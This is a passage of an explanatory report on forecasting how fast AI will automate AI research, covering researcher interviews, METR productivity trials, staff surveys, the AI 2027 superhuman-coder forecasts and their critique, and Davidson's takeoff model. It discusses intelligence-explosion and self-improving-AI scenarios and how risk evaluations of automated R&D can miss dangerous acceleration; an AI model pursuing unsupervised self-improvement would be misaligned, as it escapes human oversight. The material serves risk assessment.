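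Owen's participants had published at leading conferences or had similar experience. Four had helped develop large language models at frontier companies or leading open-source ones, and the other four worked on topics such as model architecture and interpretability. Each described their daily work, from high-level planning to debugging, in a one-hour interview.

Six of the eight researchers stressed that choosing what to work on is vital to a project, but their descriptions suggest that it takes little time compared with coding and debugging. A forecaster who weights each activity by the hours it takes will therefore give this choice little weight, even though a bad choice can waste all the engineering that follows.

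All eight researchers expected automation over the next five years to concentrate on implementation, such as coding and debugging, rather than on creating hypotheses or analysing results. They disagreed about its extent. Two thought that by 2029 AI agents would write code and run experiments from plain-language descriptions, which could automate half or more of their work. Four expected better assistants but little full automation. Two expected only modest help, and one participant called a productivity gain of 20–50% an extremely optimistic upper bound.

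The researchers also disagreed about how much time a given advance would save. Owen asked what would happen if AI could replace a model's attention mechanism (the part that relates the words of a text to one another) with a "sparse" version that needs less compute, then retrain and test the model. *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D* (Owen, 2024), a shorter account of the same interviews, reports one participant's estimate that such an AI would automate 60% of their time. Another put the saving at "hours or days in a multi-month project". By Amdahl's law, the first estimate allows a speedup of up to 2.5 times, and the second barely more than 1. These two people could agree on a list of tasks and the order in which AI would master them, and still produce very different forecasts.

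Some participants doubted that automating implementation would help much even if it worked. Four pointed out that having to check unreliable work could use up the time saved. Two thought researchers need to know the details of an implementation to understand their results. Three thought running the agents might take too much compute, which a laboratory could use for experiments instead.

The five years are not over, but some of the predictions can already be checked. Engineering was automated first, as predicted. Claude now writes a large majority of the code merged into Anthropic's production codebases, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The two most optimistic participants look closest on the extent of automation, since AI was doing 26% of Anthropic's research and development work with only high-level supervision by August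 2026. The worry about checking was also justified, at least in ordinary software companies. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, followed 718 firms as they adopted AI coding tools. Coding productivity rose more than output did because, with AI agents, reviews took longer and more changes needed revision.

A year later, researchers still broadly agreed on the order. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers in August and September 2025, 17 of whom described AI mastering programming first and becoming capable of autonomous research later. One researcher at a frontier company thought a model that is really good at coding is "almost already very good at ML R&D", which resembles Lifland's view that the skills will arrive close together. The researchers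 disagreed about what would follow, and academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than those at the leading companies. Only 25 of the 182 people invited took part, and many of the 25 worked on self-improving AI or came through personal recommendations, so the agreement may partly reflect who took part.

### Why the separate answers multiplied to 14

Jared Leibowich, Nikola Jurkovic and Tom Davidson conducted the five interviews in March 2024, and Forethought published them a year later. They first asked how long a large project that the interviewee had worked on would have taken with the 30 fast copies of every employee. Next they asked how soon the company would make the overall progress that would otherwise take 3, 10 or 30 years. After these questions, they went through a list of possible gains, namely experiments without bugs, better-designed experiments, smaller experiments,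 and better allocation of people and chips.

The table gives the answers as speedups. For the overall pace, it uses the shortest period for which each person gave a figure. The products use the geometric midpoint of each range.

| Researcher | Past project | Overall pace | No bugs | Better design | Smaller experiments | Better allocation | Product of the four gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
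| 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.3 | 1.15 | 1.05 | 1.2 | 1.9 |
| 2 | 2 to 10 | 3.3 | 1.5 to 2 | less than "no bugs" | more than "no bugs" | about the same as "no bugs" | about 8 |
| 3 | 8 to 11 | 20 | 2 to 5 | 2 to 4 | 10 | 10 to 100 | about 2,800 |
| 4 | 10 | 10 | 2 to 5 | 2 to 5 | "massively speeds things up" | "doesn't matter very much" | 10 or more |
| 5 | no figure | 3 | 1.05 | 1.1 to 1.15 | 1.15 to 1.2 | 1.05 | 1.5 |

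(Researcher 2's product assumes 1.3, 2 and 1.7 for the three answers given in words. Researcher 4's product of 10 leaves out the "massive" gain.)

The averages of 5 and 14 that Kokotajlo and Lifland report are geometric means. The overall-pace column gives 5. The last column gives about 14 if Researcher 4's massive gain counts as no gain, and about 18 if it counts as a factor of 3.

Kokotajlo and Lifland write that the product of the separate answers is "typically" much higher than the direct answer, but most of the gap comes from Researcher 3. Without Researcher 3, the direct answers average 3.5 and the products average between 4 and 5. Researcher 1's direct answers ranged from 1.5 for three years of progress to 3 for thirty, and their product falls within that range. Researcher 5's product is half their direct answer. So the interviews are weak evidence that people generally give higher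 estimates when they estimate the parts separately.

Overlap between the factors could explain some of the gap. One interviewee pointed out that a "bug" might include running an experiment to answer a misguided question. Better experiment design would prevent the same mistake, so multiplying the gains from fewer bugs and better design counts it twice.

Optimism in each answer would have a similar effect. If all four factors were 30% too high, their product would be 2.9 times too high, so a true value of 5 would be estimated as 14. The questions may have encouraged optimism, because every item on the list was a benefit. One interviewee warned that extra researchers might slow a project down by creating more work for each other, but the product leaves this out because the list had no item for it.

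The direct answers may also have been too cautious, because people gave them just after discussing what would hold a project back and before hearing the list of gains. If the list reminded them of real opportunities, the product contains information that the direct answers lack. The answers about past projects also have a geometric mean of about 5, which gives some support to the lower figure. But that question came first, and people may have repeated roughly the same number when asked about the overall pace.

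Finally, the two figures measure different things. Forethought notes that most of the separate answers describe how much sooner the experiments would finish, not how much sooner the whole project would. This could explain Researcher 5's low product. If experiments take up half of a project and go 1.5 times as fast, while the rest goes 30 times as fast, the whole project goes 2.9 times as fast, close to the direct answer of 3. The direct answers also include progress from larger training runs, which is why Kokotajlo and Lifland double 5 to 10. If the separate gains concern only software, 14 should be compared with 10. Using the product in AI 2027's interview estimate would then give 14 × 2.5 = 35, not the 70 that comes from doubling the product too.

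The data are not enough to tell these explanations apart. Nobody has worked at a company like the one in the scenario, so there is no true value to compare 5 and 14 with. The interview script did not include a question about how much the gains overlapped, or a request for a new overall figure after the list, which would have shown whether going through it changed anyone's mind. The individual answers are also too unstable for fine distinctions. Researcher 4 expected progress to go 10 times faster over the first three years' worth of progress but only about 3 times faster over ten years' worth, a proportionally larger difference than the one between 5 and 14.

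### Developers who felt faster and worked more slowly

All of these answers concern imaginary situations. People should find it easier to say how much AI helped with work they have just done, and METR tested whether they can. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers who had worked on their software projects for five years on average. The developers listed 246 real tasks, each of which was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI use.

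The developers expected AI to reduce their working time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had reduced it by 20%, but tasks took 19% longer with AI. They thought AI had made them 1.25 times as fast when it had made them 0.84 times as fast, so they overestimated the speedup by a factor of about 1.5. Outside experts' predictions were even further off, with economists predicting a 39% reduction in working time and machine learning researchers 38%.

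The developers forecast how long each task would take with and without AI. Later, they gave a single estimate of AI's effect across the whole study. The hundreds of task forecasts and the later estimate gave nearly the same answer, and both were wrong about the direction of AI's effect. Averaging over many tasks reduces the random errors in individual forecasts, but it cannot remove an error they share.

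The slowdown result is now out of date, since it came from experts using early-2025 tools on large projects they already knew well. The gap between self-reported and measured effects is more relevant to forecasting, but there is little evidence of how general it is. In May 2026 METR knew of no other study that had compared self-reports with a field experiment on the same people and the same measure.

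METR struggled to repeat the trial because developers had come to rely on AI. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that began in August 2025 and covered 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. With AI, ten developers from the first trial took 18% less time and the new recruits took 4% less, but both confidence intervals include no effect. Some developers refused to join because they did not want to do half of their work without AI, and a cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably led more to refuse. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

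The experiment therefore missed many of the tasks on which AI helped most, and METR thinks its results probably understate the benefit. Time had also become harder to measure because developers often worked on something else while an agent ran. Adding more tasks could not solve either problem, because the sample no longer represented the developers' work.

METR has since tried a design in which nobody has to give up AI. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants each spent eight hours speeding up the same model-training program, using one of two randomly assigned Claude models. People with the newer Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8x speedup. This design avoids the problem of withheld tasks, but it compares two models on a single task, so a forecaster would still have to estimate how much the older model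 helps and how much of research consists of such tasks.

### What a staff survey can measure

Surveys remain the easiest way to ask about a whole job, but the answers depend heavily on the question. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The median respondent reported working 3 times as fast with AI, but the median estimates of how much AI multiplied the value of their work were only 1.4 to 2. This is partly because people use AI for tasks they would otherwise have skipped. A researcher might build an interactive display of their data in an hour instead of a week, but the display may add little to the project. Even two questions about value that METR had designed to be equivalent produced different answers.

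To estimate how much AI speeds up overall AI progress, a forecaster needs to know how much value it adds to researchers' work, and must then adjust that figure for limited compute. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* considers a survey in which Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain from Mythos Preview, a Claude model. If staff meant that AI was as useful as having every employee do everything four times as fast, overall AI progress would be about 1.75 times as fast. If they meant only that their current tasks would take four times as long without AI, the effect would be much smaller. Anthropic had not published the wording of the survey question.

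Self-reports can also err in the other direction. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. Because the model had reached the top of most of Anthropic's automated tests, Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The crucial question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it, and Anthropic reported that none of the 16 thought it could.

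METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, published in May 2026, criticized the answer options. The lowest was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Someone who considered the event practically impossible and someone who gave it a 45% chance would have chosen the same answer, so even a unanimous result could not establish that the risk was very low. METR recommended adding an option below 1% or letting people enter any percentage.

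Five of the 16 did not choose the lowest answer at first. Anthropic contacted those five and concluded that they had been thinking of a different threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It did not follow up in the same way with people whose first answer suggested low risk. One of the five never directly answered the question, but Anthropic's summary counted that person as a no. The survey's introduction described the survey as a main input for ruling the capability in or out, and a heading over the key question mentioned abilities "that we don't expect to see". METR had only summaries of the follow-up conversations and found no sign of strong pressure, but all of these features could push answers towards low risk.

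METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, because of its own tests and because months of public use had produced no credible reports of Opus 4.6 automating a whole field. It also objected to using a question about replacing a researcher to rule out dangerous acceleration. AI could take over all the coding, experiments and analysis while people still chose the direction of research. Progress might then speed up enormously, even though every respondent could truthfully say that AI had not replaced a researcher.

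## The first superhuman coder: listing missing skills or extending a trend

Takeoff in AI 2027 begins when a company has a superhuman coder, so the scenario also needed a date for that milestone. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) estimates the date in two ways. The *trend method* extrapolates the growth in the length of tasks AI can complete. The *gap method* starts from when an AI masters a research engineering benchmark, then adds time for each skill it would still lack at a real company. Forecasters at FutureSearch also used the gap method.

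The table gives the original medians from April 2025, with 80% intervals in brackets. The last row includes each forecaster's judgement about matters outside the models, such as geopolitics.

| | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trend method | August 2027 (October 2025 to 2039) | 2027 (2025 to 2033) | |
| Gap method | December 2028 (December 2025 to after 2050) | 2027 (2025 to 2044) | 2032 (2026 to after 2050) |
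| All things considered | 2030 (2026 to after 2050) | 2028 (2026 to 2040) | 2033 (2027 to after 2050) |

Lifland's medians under the two methods differ by 16 months, and Jurkovic's fall in the same year. The differences between forecasters are larger, with medians under the gap method ranging from 2027 to 2032.

### Extending the trend

An AI's *time horizon* is the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, where length is the time a skilled human takes. METR estimates it using a suite of mostly software tasks that people have also attempted. In March 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a time horizon of 15 minutes at an 80% success rate.

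Lifland and Jurkovic first chose the time horizon that a superhuman coder would need. Jurkovic's median was 1.5 months of working time. Lifland thought six months would be enough on a company's real projects, but he raised this to 10 years for METR's suite because its tasks are tidier than real work and the people METR timed were often neither top experts nor familiar with the code.

They then estimated that the time horizon doubles every 4.5 months, with an interval of 2.5 to 9. It had doubled every 7 months since 2019 but every 3.5 months since 2024. Lifland gave a 45% chance that the doubling time would stay constant, a 45% chance that each doubling would take 10% less time than the one before, and a 10% chance that each would take 10% longer. The case for faster doublings rested partly on the recent acceleration and partly on an intuition that going from one-month to two-month tasks requires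 less new skill than going from one-day to two-day tasks.

If the doublings shrink, n of them take 4.5 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) / 0.1 months. With the median inputs, the two curves give:

| | Lifland (10 work-years) | Jurkovic (1.5 work-months) |
|---|---|---|
| Doublings needed from 15 minutes | 16.3 | 9.9 |
| Months at a constant pace | 73 | 45 |
| Months if each doubling takes 10% less time | 37 | 29 |

Whether the doubling time stays constant or shrinks changes Lifland's forecast by three years. It also determines how much the choice of threshold matters. His threshold is 83 times Jurkovic's, which adds 29 months if the doubling time stays constant but only 8 if it shrinks.

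Lifland and Jurkovic then add about 4 months for making the AI fast and cheap enough, subtract about 1 month because companies have better models than they release, and shorten the remaining time because AI will help with the research along the way. With Lifland's medians, the last adjustment cuts the time nearly in half.

### Adding up the gaps

The gap method starts with RE-Bench, a METR benchmark of research-engineering tasks such as writing training scripts and speeding up code. The median human expert scores 0.66 after eight hours, and the best AI in early 2025 scored about 0.6. Lifland and Jurkovic set mastery at 1.5, roughly the average they expected from the best human. An S-shaped curve fitted to past scores reached 1.5 in 2026. For the simulation, they used their own wider ranges for that date, September 2025 to January 2031 for Lifland and August 2025 to November 2026 for Jurkovic.

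An AI that had mastered RE-Bench would still be far from a superhuman coder, because the benchmark's tasks are short and self-contained, and the AI can check its score as it works. The list of gaps covers these differences. Each milestone includes all the earlier ones, so the times can be added. The table gives median months of progress at the 2024 pace.

| Gap | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
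|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon: month-long projects with clear tests | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Engineering complexity: very large codebases | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Feedback loops: vague goals and no tests provided | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Parallel projects: several that interact | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Specialization: the company's exact projects | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Cost and speed: 30 times as many agents, each 30 times as fast | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
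| Everything else | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |
| Sum of medians | 42.5 | 32.6 | 74.6 |

(The median of the simulated total is higher than the sum, because each gap could turn out far longer than its median but not far below zero. The simulation also correlates the gaps, so that one long gap tends to come with others.)

Lifland relied heavily on judgement to estimate the row for feedback loops. AI systems often do well on RE-Bench by making many attempts and keeping the best, and he guessed that taking this away would set progress back by 1 to 18 months. He guessed that this covers only 5% to 50% of the gap to work that is truly hard to evaluate, so he multiplied the time by 2 to 20. (The write-up has 10 instead of 20, but only 20 gives the published range.) He then supposed that an AI able to do huge coding projects would already have crossed 50% to 90% of the gap, so he multiplied by 0.1 to 0.5. The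 AI model o3-mini combined the three ranges into 0.8 to 45 months, and Lifland kept that result because it seemed roughly right.

The time-horizon gap is the largest item in both Lifland's and Jurkovic's estimates, and it depends on the same kind of extrapolation as the trend method. The other main influence on their forecasts is AI's help with research before the superhuman coder arrives, without which Lifland's median would have been four years later.

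### Objections to the curve and its inputs

In 2025, a computational physicist who blogs as titotal examined the forecast's code and published a long critique, focusing on the curve in which each doubling of the time horizon takes less time than the last. Any number of these doublings takes less than 45 months in total, so the curve reaches an infinite time horizon by then from any starting point. A Reddit user changed the starting value from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, and the most likely date for the superhuman coder was still in 2026, although the median moved to 2035. That change adds 36 doublings, which would take over 13 years at a constant pace.

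Lifland answered that a forecaster who lowers the starting value should also lower the chance of shrinking doublings, because the arguments for shrinking doublings are stronger for long tasks. That is fair, but the original code did not link the starting value to that chance. It also fixed the shrinkage at 10%, with no uncertainty, although this was one of the most influential numbers in the forecast.

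The historical data could not determine the shape of the trend. Two accelerating curves that titotal fitted to METR's 11 data points matched them about equally well, but by 2030 one reached an infinite time horizon and the other a time horizon of a few months.

Later work weakens one argument for acceleration. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes differ little in difficulty for AI. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The best models' time horizons rose through most of that easier range between 2023 and 2024, which may explain part of the speedup that Lifland and Jurkovic observed. But growth stayed fast afterwards, at about tenfold a year, or a doubling every 3.6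 months, according to *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of METR's January 2026 update.

The fixed starting value of 15 minutes mattered less. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) varied how METR estimates the human times. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At a constant 4.5 months per doubling, that shift equals about five months. Lifland's 80% interval for the required horizon, from 1 month to 1,200 years, spans more than five years at the same rate.

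Some of the other inputs had little support or contradicted each other. titotal ran the speedup formula backwards and found that it implied AI progress was about two-thirds faster in 2025 than in 2022, but Jurkovic had estimated that AI tools made algorithmic progress only 3% to 30% faster. In the gap method, Lifland's median for mastering RE-Bench was almost two years away. A time horizon that doubled every 4.5 months would have reached about 7 hours by then, but he separately guessed that it would be under 3 hours.

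The sharpest complaint concerned the RE-Bench curve. Lifland and Jurkovic had presented a curve fitted to real scores, but their simulation used their personal ranges. The fit also depended on an assumed maximum score of about 2. When titotal fitted the curve without fixing the maximum, it levelled off almost immediately. Lifland reasonably replied that such a fit deserves no weight, since reference solutions already score 1.0. But a reader could easily have thought that the forecast came from the fitted curve.

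### The defence of a "least bad" model

Lifland, replying for himself and Kokotajlo, accepted several of the errors, paid titotal a $500 bounty, and defended the forecast as the "least bad" model of its kind. He argued that publishing it let readers see where the dates came from and let others criticize and improve it, and that a forecaster who includes only what the data can support must leave out things that plainly matter. In titotal's view, each complication needed its own justification, and a complicated model without one was worse than a simple curve.

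The forecast's later history supports Lifland on the first point. He had already revised it in May 2025, following suggestions from Peter Johnson. The trend method's median moved to February 2029 and the gap method's to March 2030. Better modelling of diminishing returns to research had the largest effect, adding 13 months to the trend method and 8 to the gap method. The revision also let the doublings start shrinking later, and treated both the starting point and the amount of shrinkage as uncertain. None of the listed changes was a new estimate for any of the gaps.

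More corrections came in December 2025. The code had interpolated the progress multiplier wrongly, giving 3.06 instead of 1.87 halfway to the superhuman coder, which made the median about 9 months too early. The intended formula never falls below 1, however far back one runs it, so it would also have removed the conflict with 2022 that titotal found. Lifland also found a mistake in his reasoning about cost and speed. Correcting it would have changed his estimate from 6.9 months to between 0.7 and 1.9 years. By then the group had a new model to replace both methods.

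People could find these errors, including the 9-month bug, because the code and reasoning were public. An unexplained forecast of "2028" can't be checked this way, but it also has no code that could contain a bug.

### Whether the list of gaps added information

Lifland put significantly more weight on the gap method, because he thought it useful to model the gaps explicitly instead of allowing for them in the required time horizon. The two treatments can be compared. In the trend method, his allowance was the increase from 6 months to 10 years, a factor of 20. That takes 4.3 doublings, or about 19 months at a constant pace. In the gap method, complexity, feedback loops, parallel projects, specialization and everything else add up to 17.6 months. Five estimates gave almost the same answer as one. (The match is partly luck, since the factor of 20 also allows for METR's weaker human baselines,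 and it would be worth only 5 months if the doublings shrink.)

The list was more useful for showing where the forecasters disagreed. For the time-horizon gap, where everyone could work from METR's data, the three estimates range from 12.7 to 18 months, and FutureSearch's is the lowest. For those five other gaps, FutureSearch's total is 48 months, compared with Lifland's 17.6 and Jurkovic's 10.6. The final medians of 2027, 2028 and 2032 alone don't show that FutureSearch was more optimistic about the trend and much more pessimistic about messy work.

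But most of the rows contain guesses. Lifland and Jurkovic say they estimated the gaps other than time horizon and cost much less rigorously. "Everything else" is the fourth-largest item on Lifland's list, and neither he nor Jurkovic gives any reasoning for it. The explanation under FutureSearch's estimate of 14.7 months repeats the one for feedback loops word for word, presumably by mistake. Lifland also conceded that the RE-Bench stage was partly left over from a version written before METR published its time-horizon data, and that the model might be better without it.

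The list mostly added guesses, but they were about the right obstacles. It named feedback loops as a separate obstacle in April 2025, so later evidence could be used to assess that obstacle specifically.

### Clark's route from separate skills to a probability

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, also worked from a list of skills, but he did not estimate how long each would take. In *Automating AI Research* (May 2026), he reviewed public evidence on the parts of AI research and put the chance of "no-human-involved AI R&D" by the end of 2028 at more than 60%. He used the phrase to mean an AI that could plausibly build its successor on its own.

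| Skill | Earlier result | Result by spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixing real software problems (SWE-Bench) | about 2%, late 2023 | 93.9% |
| Reproducing published results (CORE-Bench) | 21.5%, September 2024 | 95.5% |
| Machine learning competitions (MLE-Bench) | 16.9%, October 2024 | 64.4% |
| Speeding up a small training program | 2.9 times, May 2025 | 52 times |
| Improving small language models (PostTrainBench) | | 25–28%, against 51% for human researchers |

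Clark also cited the growth in time horizon, from about 30 seconds in 2022 to about 12 hours in 2026, and less numerical evidence that AI can write low-level code for chips, manage other AI systems and run small alignment experiments. He inferred from this that AI could already automate much, and perhaps all, of AI engineering. He argued that, apart from rare inventions such as the transformer, AI advances when people scale up a system, see what breaks and fix it, so an AI with no great ideas could still improve itself, though more slowly. He thought huge investment in automating research made success even more likely.

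Clark used the list as evidence for his 60%, but he estimated the probability directly. He gave the skills no weights or individual probabilities, and stressed the overall pattern over any one result. Someone could accept every row of the table and still arrive at 30%, which is close to the estimate Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research gave that spring. He put the probability of full automation of AI research by the end of 2028 at slightly below 30%, up from 15%.

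The inference is weak mainly because of how skills get onto such a list. A benchmark needs tasks that a program can grade with little effort, and AI companies can most easily train their models on the same kind of task. AI should therefore be unusually good at the skills with rising scores. If AI can't do research without humans until it has every skill involved, the date depends on the slowest one, which may have no benchmark. *Three years of progress in 500 lines of code* describes a common version of this worry, which concerns research taste. Even peer review often cannot show how important an idea will be, so the feedback takes years.

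The benchmarks can also exaggerate the skills they do measure. METR found in March 2026 that project maintainers would reject about half of the recent AI solutions that passed the tests in a version of SWE-Bench. The 12-hour time horizon for Claude Opus 4.6 is imprecise too. METR's interval ran from 5 to 66 hours because the suite had too few tasks that the model could not do, as the newsletter Understanding AI pointed out.

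Clark acknowledged much of this, writing that it was not yet clear how much of research, as opposed to engineering, AI could automate. Events since then fit both his argument and the objection. He had cited, among other targets, OpenAI's plan for an automated "research intern" by September 2026, and OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company met it. The intern carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set priorities and judge which ideas to pursue.

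### What one time horizon hides

Greenblatt's higher probability came largely from AI's unexpectedly strong performance on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) estimates that AI's time horizon at 50% success is about 20 times longer on these tasks than on METR's suite. Greenblatt had expected it to be 4 times longer. He thought the time horizon was 2 or 3 times shorter on randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies than on METR's suite.

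If the figure for METR's suite is 12 hours, these ratios give 240 hours for easily checked software and 4 to 6 hours for company tasks, so a forecaster who extends only the 12-hour figure describes neither kind of work. The 240 hours equal the 1.5 months of work that Jurkovic set as the threshold for a superhuman coder, although his threshold was for 80% success.

AI does better on tasks that are easy to check, because companies can train models on them and because an AI doing one can write its own tests and keep correcting its mistakes until the tests pass. Greenblatt had an AI work this way on two software projects that would take people 3 to 30 years of work, and it completed what looked like 3 to 12 months' worth on each. On an AI research task that was also easy to check but needed good ideas, it made between a few days' and a little over a week's progress, spending most of its effort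 on small adjustments.

Little AI research consists of easily checked tasks. According to Redwood Research, these tasks include implementing a precisely specified experiment, building internal tools and testing prompts against a cheap benchmark. Most machine learning research needs either expensive experiments or judgement about what to try and what the results mean. Greenblatt therefore expected excellent performance on easily checked tasks to speed research up moderately before something else held it back.

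Splitting tasks by how easy they are to check passes Epoch AI's test, because the parts are becoming automated at very different times, but it is harder to apply than it sounds. *Exploring the capabilities spike with METR's time horizon* describes an attempt to explain which of METR's tasks are easy for AI, using an AI model to grade each task on various properties. Simple, objectively measurable properties explained the pattern poorly. A forecaster who splits tasks this way will still have to decide many cases by judgement.

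METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks to its suite, as Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) describe in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. In one of the new tasks, models designed evaluations for AI, and METR's staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Progress on coding tasks remained exponential.

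Data from inside the companies suggest that the gap between benchmarks and real work is larger than Greenblatt thought. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents finish 46% of the delegated research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared time horizons at 80% success and found that estimates for METR's suite were 33 times as long as those for the same models on OpenAI's internal tasks, and 41 times as long as on Google's. The higher success threshold probably explains part of why these ratios exceed Greenblatt's factor of 2 or 3. If a fifth of the delegated tasks are impossible or badly described, for example, no AI can have an 80% time horizon above zero.

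These ratios allow a rough check on the 2025 forecasts. Lifland allowed a factor of 20 for the difference between METR's suite and real work, which now looks reasonable or somewhat low. Jurkovic's threshold of 1.5 months allowed for very little difference. In the gap method, working without tests or clear instructions added 3 months to Jurkovic's forecast, 6 to Lifland's and 18 to FutureSearch's. By Greenblatt's ratios, horizons are 40 to 60 times longer on easily checked software than on company tasks, which is between five and six doublings, or nearly two years at four months each. This is closest to FutureSearch's estimate, though the conversion is crude because the two kinds of task differ in more than feedback and their horizons grow at different speeds.

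## Tom Davidson's takeoff model: many tasks, none of them named

A forecaster can also divide cognitive work into many tasks without naming them. In *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, Davidson (2023) used a distribution of task difficulty, which gives the share of the work AI could do at each level of training. He set the whole distribution with a few numbers, so he didn't have to make separate guesses for skills such as debugging or handling vague instructions. His median forecast, now mostly of historical interest, was that AI would take about three years to go from being able to automate 20% of cognitive tasks to all of them.

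These are tasks in the whole economy, weighted by their economic value in 2020. AI counts as able to automate a task if organisations could profitably hand it to AI within a year of making that a priority, and if there is enough computing power to replace everyone doing it. Davidson's takeoff therefore ends earlier than AI 2027's, when AI can replace human professionals but does not yet far exceed them. He guessed that going from there to superintelligence would take less than a year.

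### How the loop works

Davidson measures progress in *effective compute*, which is physical computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the software. If software becomes ten times as efficient, a training run of the same physical size has ten times the effective compute. For the largest training run in the world,

effective compute = software efficiency × computation per dollar × dollars spent

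The amount of effective compute determines the share of tasks that AI can do. Davidson's central guess was that, with 2020 algorithms, 10³² operations would be enough for 20% of tasks and 10³⁶ for all of them. He called this 10,000-fold difference the *effective FLOP gap* (a FLOP is one arithmetic operation).

Automation then speeds up research. If AI takes over half the tasks, people can do twice as much of each remaining task, while AI at least keeps pace on its own half, so output doubles. As AI workers come to outnumber people, output can rise up to another fourfold, to eight times its original level. The tasks still done by people prevent it from rising further. In general, automating a share x of the tasks multiplies output by between 1/(1 − x) and 1/(1 − x)³. The exponent of 3 corresponds to an elasticity of substitution of two-thirds.

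| Share of tasks automated | Smallest gain | Largest gain |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25 times | 2 times |
| 50% | 2 times | 8 times |
| 75% | 4 times | 64 times |

(Davidson's full model lowers these gains somewhat, because some of the work also needs equipment or computing power for experiments.)

Faster research improves software and chips, with diminishing returns. Davidson fitted growth models to past data and found that each doubling of cumulative spending on software research doubles software efficiency about 1.25 times. For chip research, each doubling of cumulative spending doubles computation per dollar about five times. Davidson also assumes that once AI can automate about 6% of the economy's tasks, investors "wake up" and the share of the world's AI chips used for the largest training run triples each year until it reaches a limit. All of this raises effective compute, so AI can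 do more tasks and the cycle repeats.

| Calculation | Length of takeoff |
|---|---|
| Simple calculation with human investment only | 8 years |
| Full model with human investment only | 12 years |
| Full model with AI automation | 5 years |
| Median of 10,000 simulations with uncertain inputs | 3 years |

The last figure is lower partly because Davidson redrew any inputs that implied AI could already automate more than 1% of the economy. Such inputs tended to have wide gaps, so redrawing them reduced the median gap from 10,000 to about 2,000. The simulations also allowed for AI research being easier to automate than other work.

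The simulations had an 80% interval of 0.8 to 12.5 years. Davidson then adjusted the results by eye for what the model left out, mainly sudden jumps in ability and delays in development and deployment. His median stayed at three years, but his interval widened to 0.3 to 20 years.

### How the width of the gap changes the forecast

In Davidson's simple calculation, the length of takeoff depends heavily on the gap. It assumes that effective compute grows 2.5-fold a year and that developers can gain a one-time factor of 10 by moving more of the world's chips to a single training run. With a gap of 10,000, the remaining factor of 1,000 must come from growth, which takes about 7.5 years. With a gap of 100, the remaining factor is only 10, which takes 2.5 years. With a gap of a million, takeoff lasts more than 12 years.

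Davidson thought anything from 10 to 100,000,000 was plausible for this number. GPT-3 used about 300 times as much training compute as GPT-2, and he guessed that two more improvements of that size might cross the gap, which suggests a factor of about 100,000. He got a smaller gap of about 100 by "extrapolating heroically" from the finding that people with 10% larger brains score about 5 IQ points higher on average. He also reasoned that companies find it hard to automate part of a job, so an AI good enough to take over 20% of tasks might be nearly good enough to take over the rest. But if the hardest tasks need training on months-long projects, the gap could exceed 100,000.

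The detailed simulation therefore relies on a direct estimate of the gap, based on loose analogies. In Davidson's own tests, the gap had the second-largest effect of any input on the length of takeoff, after the total compute needed for full automation.

In the simulation, if the compute needed for full automation stays fixed, a wider gap makes takeoff longer but brings full automation sooner, because AI reaches the 20% mark and starts helping with research earlier. This would be hard to see by judgement alone.

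### What a distribution of tasks leaves out

Because the share of automated tasks rises smoothly, Davidson can model AI that helps a little, then a lot, without choosing milestones. He can also model bottlenecks, since the tasks AI can't yet do limit the benefit of automating the others. A forecast that divides the work only into "implementation" and "selection" has to treat each as a single unit.

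But the model can't show which activity lags or why, because its tasks differ only in how much effective compute they require. If AI got stuck at 90% of tasks, the model would imply that the last tenth needs larger training runs or better algorithms, even if the real obstacle were that nobody had a reliable way to grade the work. Redwood Research found that AI handles far longer software tasks when they are easy to check, which suggests that grading matters a great deal. Davidson lists data and training environments among the things he did not model.

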